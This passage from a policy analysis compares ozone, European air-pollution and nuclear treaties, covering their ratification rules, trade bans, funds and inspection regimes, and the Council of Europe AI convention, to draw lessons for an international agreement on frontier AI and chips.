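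States joined the strict protocol faster than the loose convention. The protocol entered into force 15 months after its adoption, while the convention took 42 months. Only 13 states had joined the convention when governments adopted the protocol. According to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, a state can join the protocol only if it is also a party to the convention. Many states therefore probably joined the convention in order to join the protocol. The protocol also benefited from timing, because scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the convention.

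Each amendment then started a new round of ratifications, and the early rounds were slow. Five years after its adoption, the Copenhagen Amendment had 73 parties, fewer than half as many as the protocol had at the time. China and India each took more than ten years to accept the amendment.

### What drew states into the Montreal Protocol

The protocol's minimum participation rule gave weight to the states that used the most CFCs. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties with two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption had ratified it. By that date 30 had ratified, including the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Community. Fourteen of them did so in December 1988. The fixed date probably worked as a deadline, although eight of the 14 were the Community and seven of its members, which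 acted together on the same day.

Because the rule used 1986 figures, a party's share could not change while others were deciding whether to ratify. A similar rule for compute would need a base year, but the figures would soon be out of date because companies add chips so quickly.

Article 5 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay their cuts by ten years. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, stresses that these countries still had to reach the same final limits as rich countries. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, called the ten-year grace period a source of instability and worked out when payments and sanctions could keep states cooperating.

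The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to set up in London in 1990, pays developing countries' costs of complying. Rich countries finance it according to the scale used for their United Nations contributions, and by July 2007 they had paid in $2.27 billion. China had joined the Vienna Convention in 1989, but it joined the protocol and accepted the London Amendment only after that agreement, in June 1991. India joined the convention in March 1991 and accepted the protocol and the amendment in June 1992. This timing fits the statistical finding that assistance attracts poorer states, and suggests that it can also attract large ones.

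Members can later reduce such payments. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The fund had received a record $965 million for the previous three years.

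The protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out. Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. A list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, took effect in May 1992, and members had a year to ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

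Negotiators had also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them. Barrett reports that experts judged this impracticable, and members never adopted it. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, but they could hardly identify every product or service that an outsider had made with AI.

Membership of the Montreal Protocol rose from 83 in September 1992 to 130 at the end of 1993, going by the dates in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*. The ban on exports to non-members and the amendment that created the fund took effect within five months of each other, so these dates cannot show which mattered more.

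### How a trade ban can make joining the better choice

Barrett considers the trade ban the main incentive in the protocol. Without one, a state that stays out can free-ride and also attract the industries that members restrict, a shift of production that economists call leakage. A ban stops leakage and makes staying out more costly with each new member.

The ten invented states from the earlier free-riding example show the effect. Each time a state follows a rule, it loses 3.5 units and all ten states, itself included, gain 1 unit each. With a trade ban, each member also loses 1 unit for every outsider, and each outsider loses 1 unit for every member. The table shows the result for a state deciding whether to join.

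| Other states already in | Joins, no ban | Stays out, no ban | Joins, with ban | Stays out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −11.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 0 |

Suppose six states are already members and the ban applies. A state that joins gains 7 because seven states now follow the rule. It loses 3.5 by following the rule itself and 3 in trade with the three outsiders, for a net gain of 0.5. If it stays out, it gains 6 from the members' efforts but loses 6 in trade with them, for a net gain of zero.

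Without the ban, joining always leaves a state 2.5 units worse off than staying out. With the ban, joining is better if at least six others have joined, but worse if five or fewer have. The outcome is therefore stable if all ten join and get 6.5 units each, or if none joins and nobody gains anything. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, this kind of coordination game.

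A minimum participation rule can help states reach the better outcome. If the treaty and its ban take effect only after seven states have ratified, the first states to ratify lose nothing while they wait. Once the seventh ratifies, the other three are better off joining. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds condition may have helped similarly, since the ban began only after most of the large consumers had joined.

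The example assumes that members will carry out the ban, although they would lose trade too. Barrett thinks the threat was credible for CFCs because production would otherwise have moved abroad and undone members' own cuts. According to Barrett, they never had to impose the ban. A threat to withhold AI chips would be credible for a similar reason if members believed that their own limits would move dangerous training elsewhere. The threat would be much weaker against a state that could make good chips itself or buy them from another outsider.

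### The case that cheap substitutes did the work

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives a different explanation for the protocol's success. According to the paper, reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available and most countries expected to gain more than they paid. Some influential states would have benefited even by acting alone. If so, the protocol succeeded mainly because it required what its most important members already wanted.

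Barrett accepts much of this. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost fairly little. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" but still thinks the treaty's design made a large difference.

Members would have had no need to impose the trade ban if the threat of it had persuaded states to join, or if most states had wanted to join anyway, so the ban's record cannot show why they joined. The order in which they joined is more informative. Cheap substitutes can explain why the United States ratified within eight months, but not why China and India waited until the fund existed.

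The Kigali Amendment also bans trade with non-members, but under the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2016), the ban starts only in 2033 and only if at least 70 parties have ratified. The amendment still gained 127 parties in five years, more than any other agreement in the family. Governments could foresee the ban, but it was probably too far off to be their main reason for joining. They also had the fund and nearly thirty years of experience with the protocol. Even so, the Ozone Secretariat missed its goal of universal ratification by October 2026, and 22 parties to the protocol had still not ratified Kigali by that November.

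The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Substitutes made the protocol affordable for the states that started it, while the fund and the threat of a trade ban brought in states that would otherwise have waited. A strict AI agreement would start in a worse position because no cheap substitute offers the benefits of frontier models without their risks, and the companies that make those models would gain less from limits than the CFC makers did.

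### Tightening rules without new ratifications

The protocol has two ways to change its rules. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and it binds every party without ratification. Members try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.

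At their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment to the protocol. According to a United Nations handbook on the protocol, the adjustments took effect for all parties in September 1993. The amendment entered into force almost nine months later and bound only the states that had ratified it.

Adjustments can make large changes. In 2007 the parties used one to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced some CFCs. By one estimate that Barrett cites, this decision would help the climate about as much as the Kyoto Protocol was designed to.

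An AI treaty could use the same method to change a compute threshold or add a test for a newly discovered danger, but the exact ozone procedure would be too slow. An adjustment takes at least a year, because members must receive a proposal six months before the meeting where they vote on it, and the change takes effect six months after formal notice of the decision. A technical committee could act within weeks, but governments would have to accept rules they had not individually approved. They may agree more readily if the committee can change only a few named numbers within fixed limits.

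### European air pollution

The second family began in 1979 with the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP), which covers pollution that drifts across borders. A major concern was sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Thirty-two countries signed the convention, which set out general principles for cooperation, according to UNECE (2019), the United Nations commission that hosts it. Governments later added eight protocols. The table lists all nine agreements roughly from loosest to strictest.

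| Agreement | Main duty | Years to entry into force | Parties (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRTAP convention, 1979 | Cooperate and limit pollution as far as possible | 3.3 | 51 |
| Monitoring protocol, 1984 | Help pay for a shared measuring network | 3.3 | 47 |
| Nitrogen oxides protocol, 1988 | Hold emissions at the 1987 level | 2.3 | 36 |
| Volatile organic compounds protocol, 1991 | Cut emissions by 30%, with easier options for some states | 5.9 | 24 |
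| First sulphur protocol, 1985 | Cut emissions or cross-border flows by 30% | 2.2 | 25 |
| Heavy metals protocol, 1998 | Reduce emissions of three metals and apply limits to industrial plants | 5.5 | 35 |
| Persistent organic pollutants protocol, 1998 | Ban or restrict listed chemicals | 5.3 | 34 |
| Second sulphur protocol, 1994 | Meet a separate national limit and apply standards to large plants | 4.1 | 29 |
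| Gothenburg Protocol, 1999 | Meet national limits for four pollutants | 5.5 | 29 |

Membership falls as the obligations become stricter, though not smoothly. The convention has 51 parties, the protocol freezing nitrogen oxide emissions has about 36, and the protocols that require larger changes have between 24 and 35.

The strictness of a protocol explains less about how quickly it entered into force. The seven protocols that limit pollution each needed 16 ratifications, so their times can be compared directly. The first sulphur protocol, which required a flat 30% cut, took about two years, while the 1991 protocol, which offered several easier options, took almost six. The later protocols were mostly slower than the early ones, perhaps because governments first had to turn long technical annexes into national law.

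Some states took far longer to ratify. Canada and Austria signed the Gothenburg Protocol in December 1999, but Canada ratified it in 2017 and Austria in 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*.

The first sulphur protocol is an example of states choosing treaties that suit them. The United Kingdom, the United States and Poland, all large emitters, stayed out. Several states that joined were already on course to meet its target. France, for example, was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power for its own reasons.

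Researchers have therefore asked whether the protocol itself reduced emissions. In 2005 the political scientists Ringquist and Kostadinova found that members had cut their sulphur emissions significantly, but after accounting for the kinds of states that had joined, they could detect no effect of the protocol. The economists Aakvik and Tjøtta later found no significant effect from either sulphur protocol.

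The nitrogen oxides protocol required only a freeze, but it appears to have done better. A 2005 study by Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines estimated that its members' emissions fell about two percentage points a year faster than they would have without it. A modest duty can evidently change more than a strict one if it applies to states that would otherwise have let their emissions grow. The comparison is rough, though, because these studies used different methods.

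IISD, a research institute, reports that the convention and its protocols helped cut certain pollutants in the region by 40 to 80%. The closure of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1989 and the switch from coal to gas also contributed, so the total fall in emissions overstates what the treaties achieved.

LRTAP has no ban on trade with states that reject its protocols and no fund comparable to the one for ozone. A state that joins the convention but rejects a protocol still benefits from its neighbours' cuts and keeps its seat at the convention's meetings. This probably explains much of the difference between the two treaty families.

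Members amended the Gothenburg Protocol in 2012 to make its duties more flexible. According to UNECE, the changes were meant to make it easier for countries in eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia to join. The amendment did not enter into force until October 2019, according to UNECE's *Report on the review of the Protocol to Abate Acidification* (2022). AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that by December 2025 the parties were working on another revision, aimed at halving the damage to health and ecosystems by 2040.

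### Starting loose and tightening later

Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN's environment programme, helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol and called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. Governments began with limited cuts and demanded more as they gained experience and substitutes improved. By 1998, they had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times, according to Barrett. KT Press reports that the world has now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

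But the Montreal Protocol, which governments strengthened so quickly, was already fairly strict when they adopted it. It had numerical limits, deadlines, a trade ban and a way to tighten its limits without new ratifications. The Vienna Convention, which had none of these, gave governments a place to negotiate, but the protocol did not depend on the convention first gaining many members.

States may also join a loose treaty without later accepting or meeting stricter limits. Barrett points out that almost every state joined the 1992 climate convention and all members complied with it, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. When the Kyoto Protocol added limits, the United States stayed out, and Canada ratified but its emissions were about 30% above its target in 2005. The convention's wide membership had not changed these governments' reasons for avoiding costly cuts.

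Barrett recommends dividing such a problem into separate but linked agreements, each enforced in the way that suits it. In a single treaty covering everything, enforcement is only as strong as it is for the part that is hardest to enforce. The Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs together with carbon dioxide and let companies earn tradable credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. Some producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerants. By one estimate, governments could have eliminated these emissions for less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

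Barrett suggested in 2008 that a separate agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol might control HFCs better. In 2016, governments instead added HFCs to the protocol itself through the Kigali Amendment. Even so, KT Press reports that atmospheric measurements do not match the HFC-23 emissions that countries report. Scientists could find that gap by sampling the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

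The argument for separate agreements applies to AI because controls on chip exports are much easier to enforce than rules on how people use models. In a single treaty, governments might weaken the chip controls to get agreement on the rules for use. If they begin with an AI framework convention instead, they could reduce the risk that no strict protocol follows by setting a date for the first one and reserving some benefit, such as access to advanced chips, for states that join it. That offer would attract few states unless the main chip-making states had agreed to it from the start.

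## Nuclear safeguards and the test ban: inspection, supply conditions and entry into force

Nuclear agreements already make access to a technology depend on inspection, and an AI agreement might do the same with advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Each member without them must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States can also sign an Additional Protocol, which is stricter. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states, refuses most nuclear sales to countries without safeguards. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions and has its own members and monitoring system.

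| Agreement | Start | Condition for entry into force | Members over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Opened July 1968, in force March 1970 | Ratification by the US, the UK, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | About 95 in 1975, 140 in 1990, 187 in 2000, 191 now (counting North Korea) |
| Basic safeguards agreements | Model text 1971 | Each takes effect separately | About 130 in 2000, 166 in 2010, 186 in June 2026 |
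| Additional Protocol | Model text May 1997 | Each takes effect separately | About 28 in 2002, 62 in 2004, 132 in 2017, 146 in June 2026 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | First met 1975 | None, as it is not a treaty | 7 in 1975, 48 since 2013 |
| CTBT | Opened September 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | 179 ratifications by July 2026, not in force |

### The treaty and its basic safeguards

The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate on disarmament.

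The treaty took effect 20 months after it opened for signature. It named only three states as essential to its entry into force, and all three had led the negotiations and wanted it to succeed. France and China did not join until 1992, but the treaty could take effect without them.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected that the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else, Pakistan would not join without India, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. All three would have had to give up a weapons programme or the option of one. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either, but it has no significant nuclear activity.

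NPT members were supposed to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of starting negotiations, but many missed that deadline by decades. Somalia ratified the treaty in 1970, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The delays did little harm because most of the late states had little or no nuclear material.

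Under a basic agreement, a state reports what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the records, measure the material and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. They aim to notice in time if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Iraq showed the weakness of this method. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. Meanwhile, it worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings, some at the same research centre the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

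### The slower spread of the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in response. The protocol is meant to let inspectors give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says states must report on every stage of producing and using nuclear fuel, including research, and on trade in listed equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places.

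The protocol spread more slowly than the NPT had. Nearly two thirds of the world's states belonged to the NPT seven years after it opened for signature, while roughly a third had a protocol in force about seven years after the IAEA approved it. The protocol figure is approximate because the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) gives later dates for 13 countries that moved to the EU's joint protocol.

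Ratification caused much of the delay. The United States signed in June 1998, but its protocol took effect in January 2009. The Philippines took more than twelve years and Russia more than seven. The 15 states then in the EU waited for one another, so all their protocols took effect on the same day in April 2004, over five years after they signed.

The protocol is stricter than the basic agreement, but it is also optional, while the NPT requires its members to accept basic safeguards, so the comparison cannot show how much of the delay came from strictness alone. Still, most states did eventually adopt the protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both agreements, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Three more have joined them since.

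The missing states matter more than the total. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria are not on the IAEA's list, which means they had not even submitted a protocol for the board's approval. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil objects to making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone. Brazil also has industrial secrets to protect, and in 2004 it put screens around its enrichment machines so that inspectors could not see their design. Egypt refuses to accept more inspection while Israel stays outside the NPT.

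All five recognised nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols, but these require far less than other states' protocols do. The NPT does not require the five to accept any inspection, and they choose which civilian sites to open. This seriously weakens the comparison with AI, because nuclear inspections mainly cover states that do not have the dangerous technology, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would have to provide for inspections in the United States and China, which lead in the field.

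After a state accepts both agreements, the IAEA must still evaluate whether it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union notes that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. Some states with very little material have an outdated version of a separate protocol, which exempts them from so many duties that the agency cannot draw any conclusion about them. An AI agreement would need a similar count of the members its inspectors had cleared.

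### Making exports depend on safeguards

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting states began meeting the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

A company in a member state that wants to sell a reactor abroad applies to its government for an export licence, and the government checks whether the reactor is on the group's shared list of controlled goods. If it is, the buyer's country must have safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the sale. The buyer's government must also promise not to use the reactor for explosives, to guard it properly, and to pass it on to another country only under the same conditions. Members tell one another about sales they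 have refused, so that a competitor does not make the sale instead. After delivery, the IAEA inspects the reactor and its fuel, and suppliers can cut off further sales if the buyer breaks its promises.

For its first 17 years, the group let a country buy a reactor if it accepted safeguards on that reactor alone, even if it was making weapons elsewhere. India and Pakistan could therefore seek imports without joining the NPT. The group adopted the stricter condition only in 1992, when the NPT already had more than 140 members. Most states must have had other reasons to join, such as reassuring their neighbours or pleasing a powerful ally.

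Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both had nuclear industries that needed imports, so the new condition may have helped persuade them. But both had also returned to civilian government, and they had agreed to full safeguards in 1991, before the group adopted the condition.

Supply conditions had their clearest effect on India. Its reactors ran well below capacity in 2007 and 2008 because they were short of uranium, which India could not freely import. India negotiated an exception, with US support, rather than join the NPT, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members make nuclear sales to India. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It also accepted an Additional Protocol, which took effect in 2014.

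Supporters of the waiver could point out that inspectors gained access to reactors they had never been able to visit. However, India received much of what the NPT offers its members without giving up its weapons. The waiver also went against NPT members' 1995 decision that new supplies should require full safeguards. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China agreed to build it two more reactors, arguing that a deal from before China joined the group in 2004 covered them. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the waiver. Several small states resisted but gave way under American pressure.

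An agreement restricting chip sales would face the same pressure from a large customer. Its members could at least decide in advance what an outsider must accept in return for an exception, and offer every outsider the same terms.

Exporters have made the Additional Protocol a condition of supply for only some nuclear sales. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have required it for buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, but they also accept a regional inspection arrangement like the one between Argentina and Brazil. The guidelines do not require the protocol for ordinary reactors and fuel, though a supplier can insist on it. The United States did so in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, whose protocol took effect in December 2010. The Emirates was easy to persuade because it wanted nuclear power and had no enrichment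 programme to protect.

### A test ban that has waited thirty years

The CTBT takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, according to the Peace and Health Blog (2026). The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, including India, Pakistan and Israel. Britain, China and Russia did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India called this requirement an attempt to coerce it and blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

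By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for it to take effect. Nine of the named states were not among the 179. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

In the United States, 48 senators voted for the test ban treaty in 1999, far short of the required two thirds. Russia cited that failure when it revoked its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

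Requiring ratification by a long list of named states is very risky because any one of them can block the treaty. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. If the treaty needed any 40 of the 44, the chance of reaching that number would be about 93%. With a list of five states and the same odds for each, the chance that all five would ratify would be about 77%.

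In practice, governments do not decide independently. Pakistan watches what India does, and Russia has now matched the US position, so one refusal can lead to others. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That would end the deadlock among the largest powers, but six other named states would still have to ratify.

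If the test ban treaty had required ratification by any 35 of the 44 listed states, rather than all of them, it would have entered into force in 2008 without the United States, China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. It would have had little direct effect, because it would have bound mostly states that had no plans to test. But it could have given inspectors legal powers and put more pressure on the states outside it.

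More than 90% of the system's 337 planned monitoring facilities are running anyway. They detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. States have tested on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. The treaty explains only part of this decline, since the United States and Russia had already stopped testing by 1992.

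The monitoring body cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said the United States would start testing too. An inspection could have helped settle the dispute. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that a new test could set off an arms race, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

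States could begin shared monitoring when they sign an AI agreement, as they did with the test ban. The agreement could take effect once its members held a set share of the world's compute, rather than waiting for a long list of named states to ratify it. If one or two states were indispensable, the text could name only those.

### Cheating, withdrawal and what inspectors learn

Few NPT members have broken the treaty, but most never wanted nuclear weapons, so the hard cases are more informative.

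North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, they found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. The inspections had worked, but other states could not agree on a response strong enough to make it comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

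The NPT requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. This would give the other members some warning, but a state could build its data centre before giving notice, much as North Korea produced plutonium while still in the NPT.

Iran hid an enrichment plant until 2002. It later applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, from January 2016 to February 2021, as part of a deal that lifted sanctions. It stopped after the United States had left the deal and restored the sanctions. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors have not returned to them since. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, according to Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).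 By November 2026, members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

Iran says that inspectors' findings could guide further attacks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of fear is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but that inspection may also reveal information that would help an enemy attack. If it reveals too much, no deal is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

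In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other monitors it. The first state complies if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the deal is worth 10 units to this state, which loses them if its secret programme is discovered. In each period the programme costs 0.5 units and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 40. The expected gain from cheating is therefore 0.1 × 40 − 0.5, or 3.5 units.

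The programme is exposed if it succeeds and may be detected if it fails. If spies and satellites detect 20% of failed efforts, the overall chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. The expected loss is then 2.8, so the state cheats. It complies only if the detection rate is above about 28%, which may require inspectors on the ground.

The watching state also has a reason to break the deal, because inspection reveals information it could use in a surprise attack. Suppose the deal is worth 6 units to it, and every ten percentage points of detection make a surprise attack worth 1 unit more. It keeps the deal as long as the detection rate is below 60%, so any rate between 28% and 60% works for both sides. If every ten points added 3 units instead, the limit would fall to 20%, below the 28% minimum, and no level of inspection would work.

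Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it no longer had banned weapons to hide. They conclude that it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. They also find that most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each side could count by itself, for example with satellites. Other scholars blame domestic politics for the lack of agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politicians object because inspections mild enough to be safe are too weak to satisfy them.

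Iran is a less clear example. It has been bombed and has good reason to fear more attacks, but a government that wanted to hide uranium would also cite that fear as its reason for keeping inspectors out. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart at the time, and in Iraq they learned the truth only after an invasion.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to see which ones states had managed to control. It compares them on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely each is used in the armed forces and the economy. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the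 rest of the country, and states could therefore accept close inspection. States reached almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons.

AI chips seem closer to the second group. A data centre can serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces on the same machines, so an inspector who could see what it was computing might learn the secrets of all of them. But frontier training is more concentrated. Inspectors who visited only the largest training sites, and checked only how much computing each run used, would see much less. Whether such limited checks could catch a determined cheat is an open technical problem.

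AI chips are easier to control at the point of sale than nuclear goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which proposes a chip agreement modelled on the NPT, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. A few governments could therefore enforce a supply condition, but one government could also ruin it by refusing to take part.

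Chips also lose their value faster than highly enriched uranium, which remains usable for decades. That long life is why Iran's missing stock is so worrying. A state that stops receiving new chips falls behind within a few years as others buy better ones, so suppliers keep their influence as long as they stay ahead in chip technology.

Counting is harder for chips than for nuclear material. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb barely changes, so the IAEA can work with a fixed quantity, but a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. A chip also looks the same whatever it has computed, so inspectors who find every chip where it should be still do not know whether someone has used them for a forbidden training run.

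The model that run produces is even harder to contain. Every new bomb needs more plutonium or uranium, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Cutting off a violator's chip supply could slow development of its next model but would not stop it from using the one it already had.

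## The Council of Europe convention on AI: a binding treaty with flexible duties

The first binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention has no inspectors and no control over supplies. Negotiators kept its duties flexible so that many states could join. It has 21 signatories, but by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, and it is still not in force.

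### What the convention requires

The convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The word "maintain" makes this duty much easier to meet, because existing laws may be enough, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Guidance and other non-binding measures can also count, and the treaty is not meant to create new human rights. A state with good laws on privacy and discrimination might have to change very little.

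| Article | What each party must do | What the party decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3: scope | Apply the treaty to public authorities and companies acting for them | How to deal with other companies, and whether to include national security |
| 6–13: principles | Take measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and similar aims | Nearly all the detail |
| 14: remedies | Give people the information to contest important decisions made with AI, and a way to complain | Which systems affect human rights "significantly" enough to count |
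| 16: risk management | Assess, document and reduce risks, and consider banning some uses | When to require testing before release, and which uses to ban, if any |
| 24: reports | Report within two years of joining, and periodically after that | Little, as the parties jointly set the format |
| 26: oversight | Have an independent body that oversees compliance | Whether to create a new body or use an existing one |

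Suppose a city's welfare office uses AI to look for fraud, and a woman loses her benefits because the system flagged her. Article 16 requires the state to have measures for assessing and reducing the risks of these systems. Article 14 requires the state to give her enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards, and the explanatory report gives human review as an example. If a bank used similar software to refuse her a loan, her protection would depend on what her country had chosen to do about private companies. The treaty might not protect her at all if an intelligence agency used the software.

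Under Article 3, parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The article also excludes national defence entirely. According to the explanatory report, the security exemption depends on what a system is for, so a tool that a government uses for both spying and ordinary policing is exempt only when used for spying.

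Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a frontier model and study it internally with few duties under the treaty. The convention sets no compute threshold and does not require tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a weapon. It mainly covers deployment and would do little about the risks of training frontier models, even if every state joined.

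Monitoring depends mostly on the parties' own reports to a conference of the parties, which can recommend how to interpret the treaty but cannot bind anyone. The conference has no fixed timetable, so the Council's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and the text provides no penalties. Article 26 is stricter and requires national oversight bodies to have enough powers, expertise and resources to do their job. But the explanatory report allows a government to place such a body inside one of its own departments, as long as the body can work independently.

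### A choice of duties for private companies

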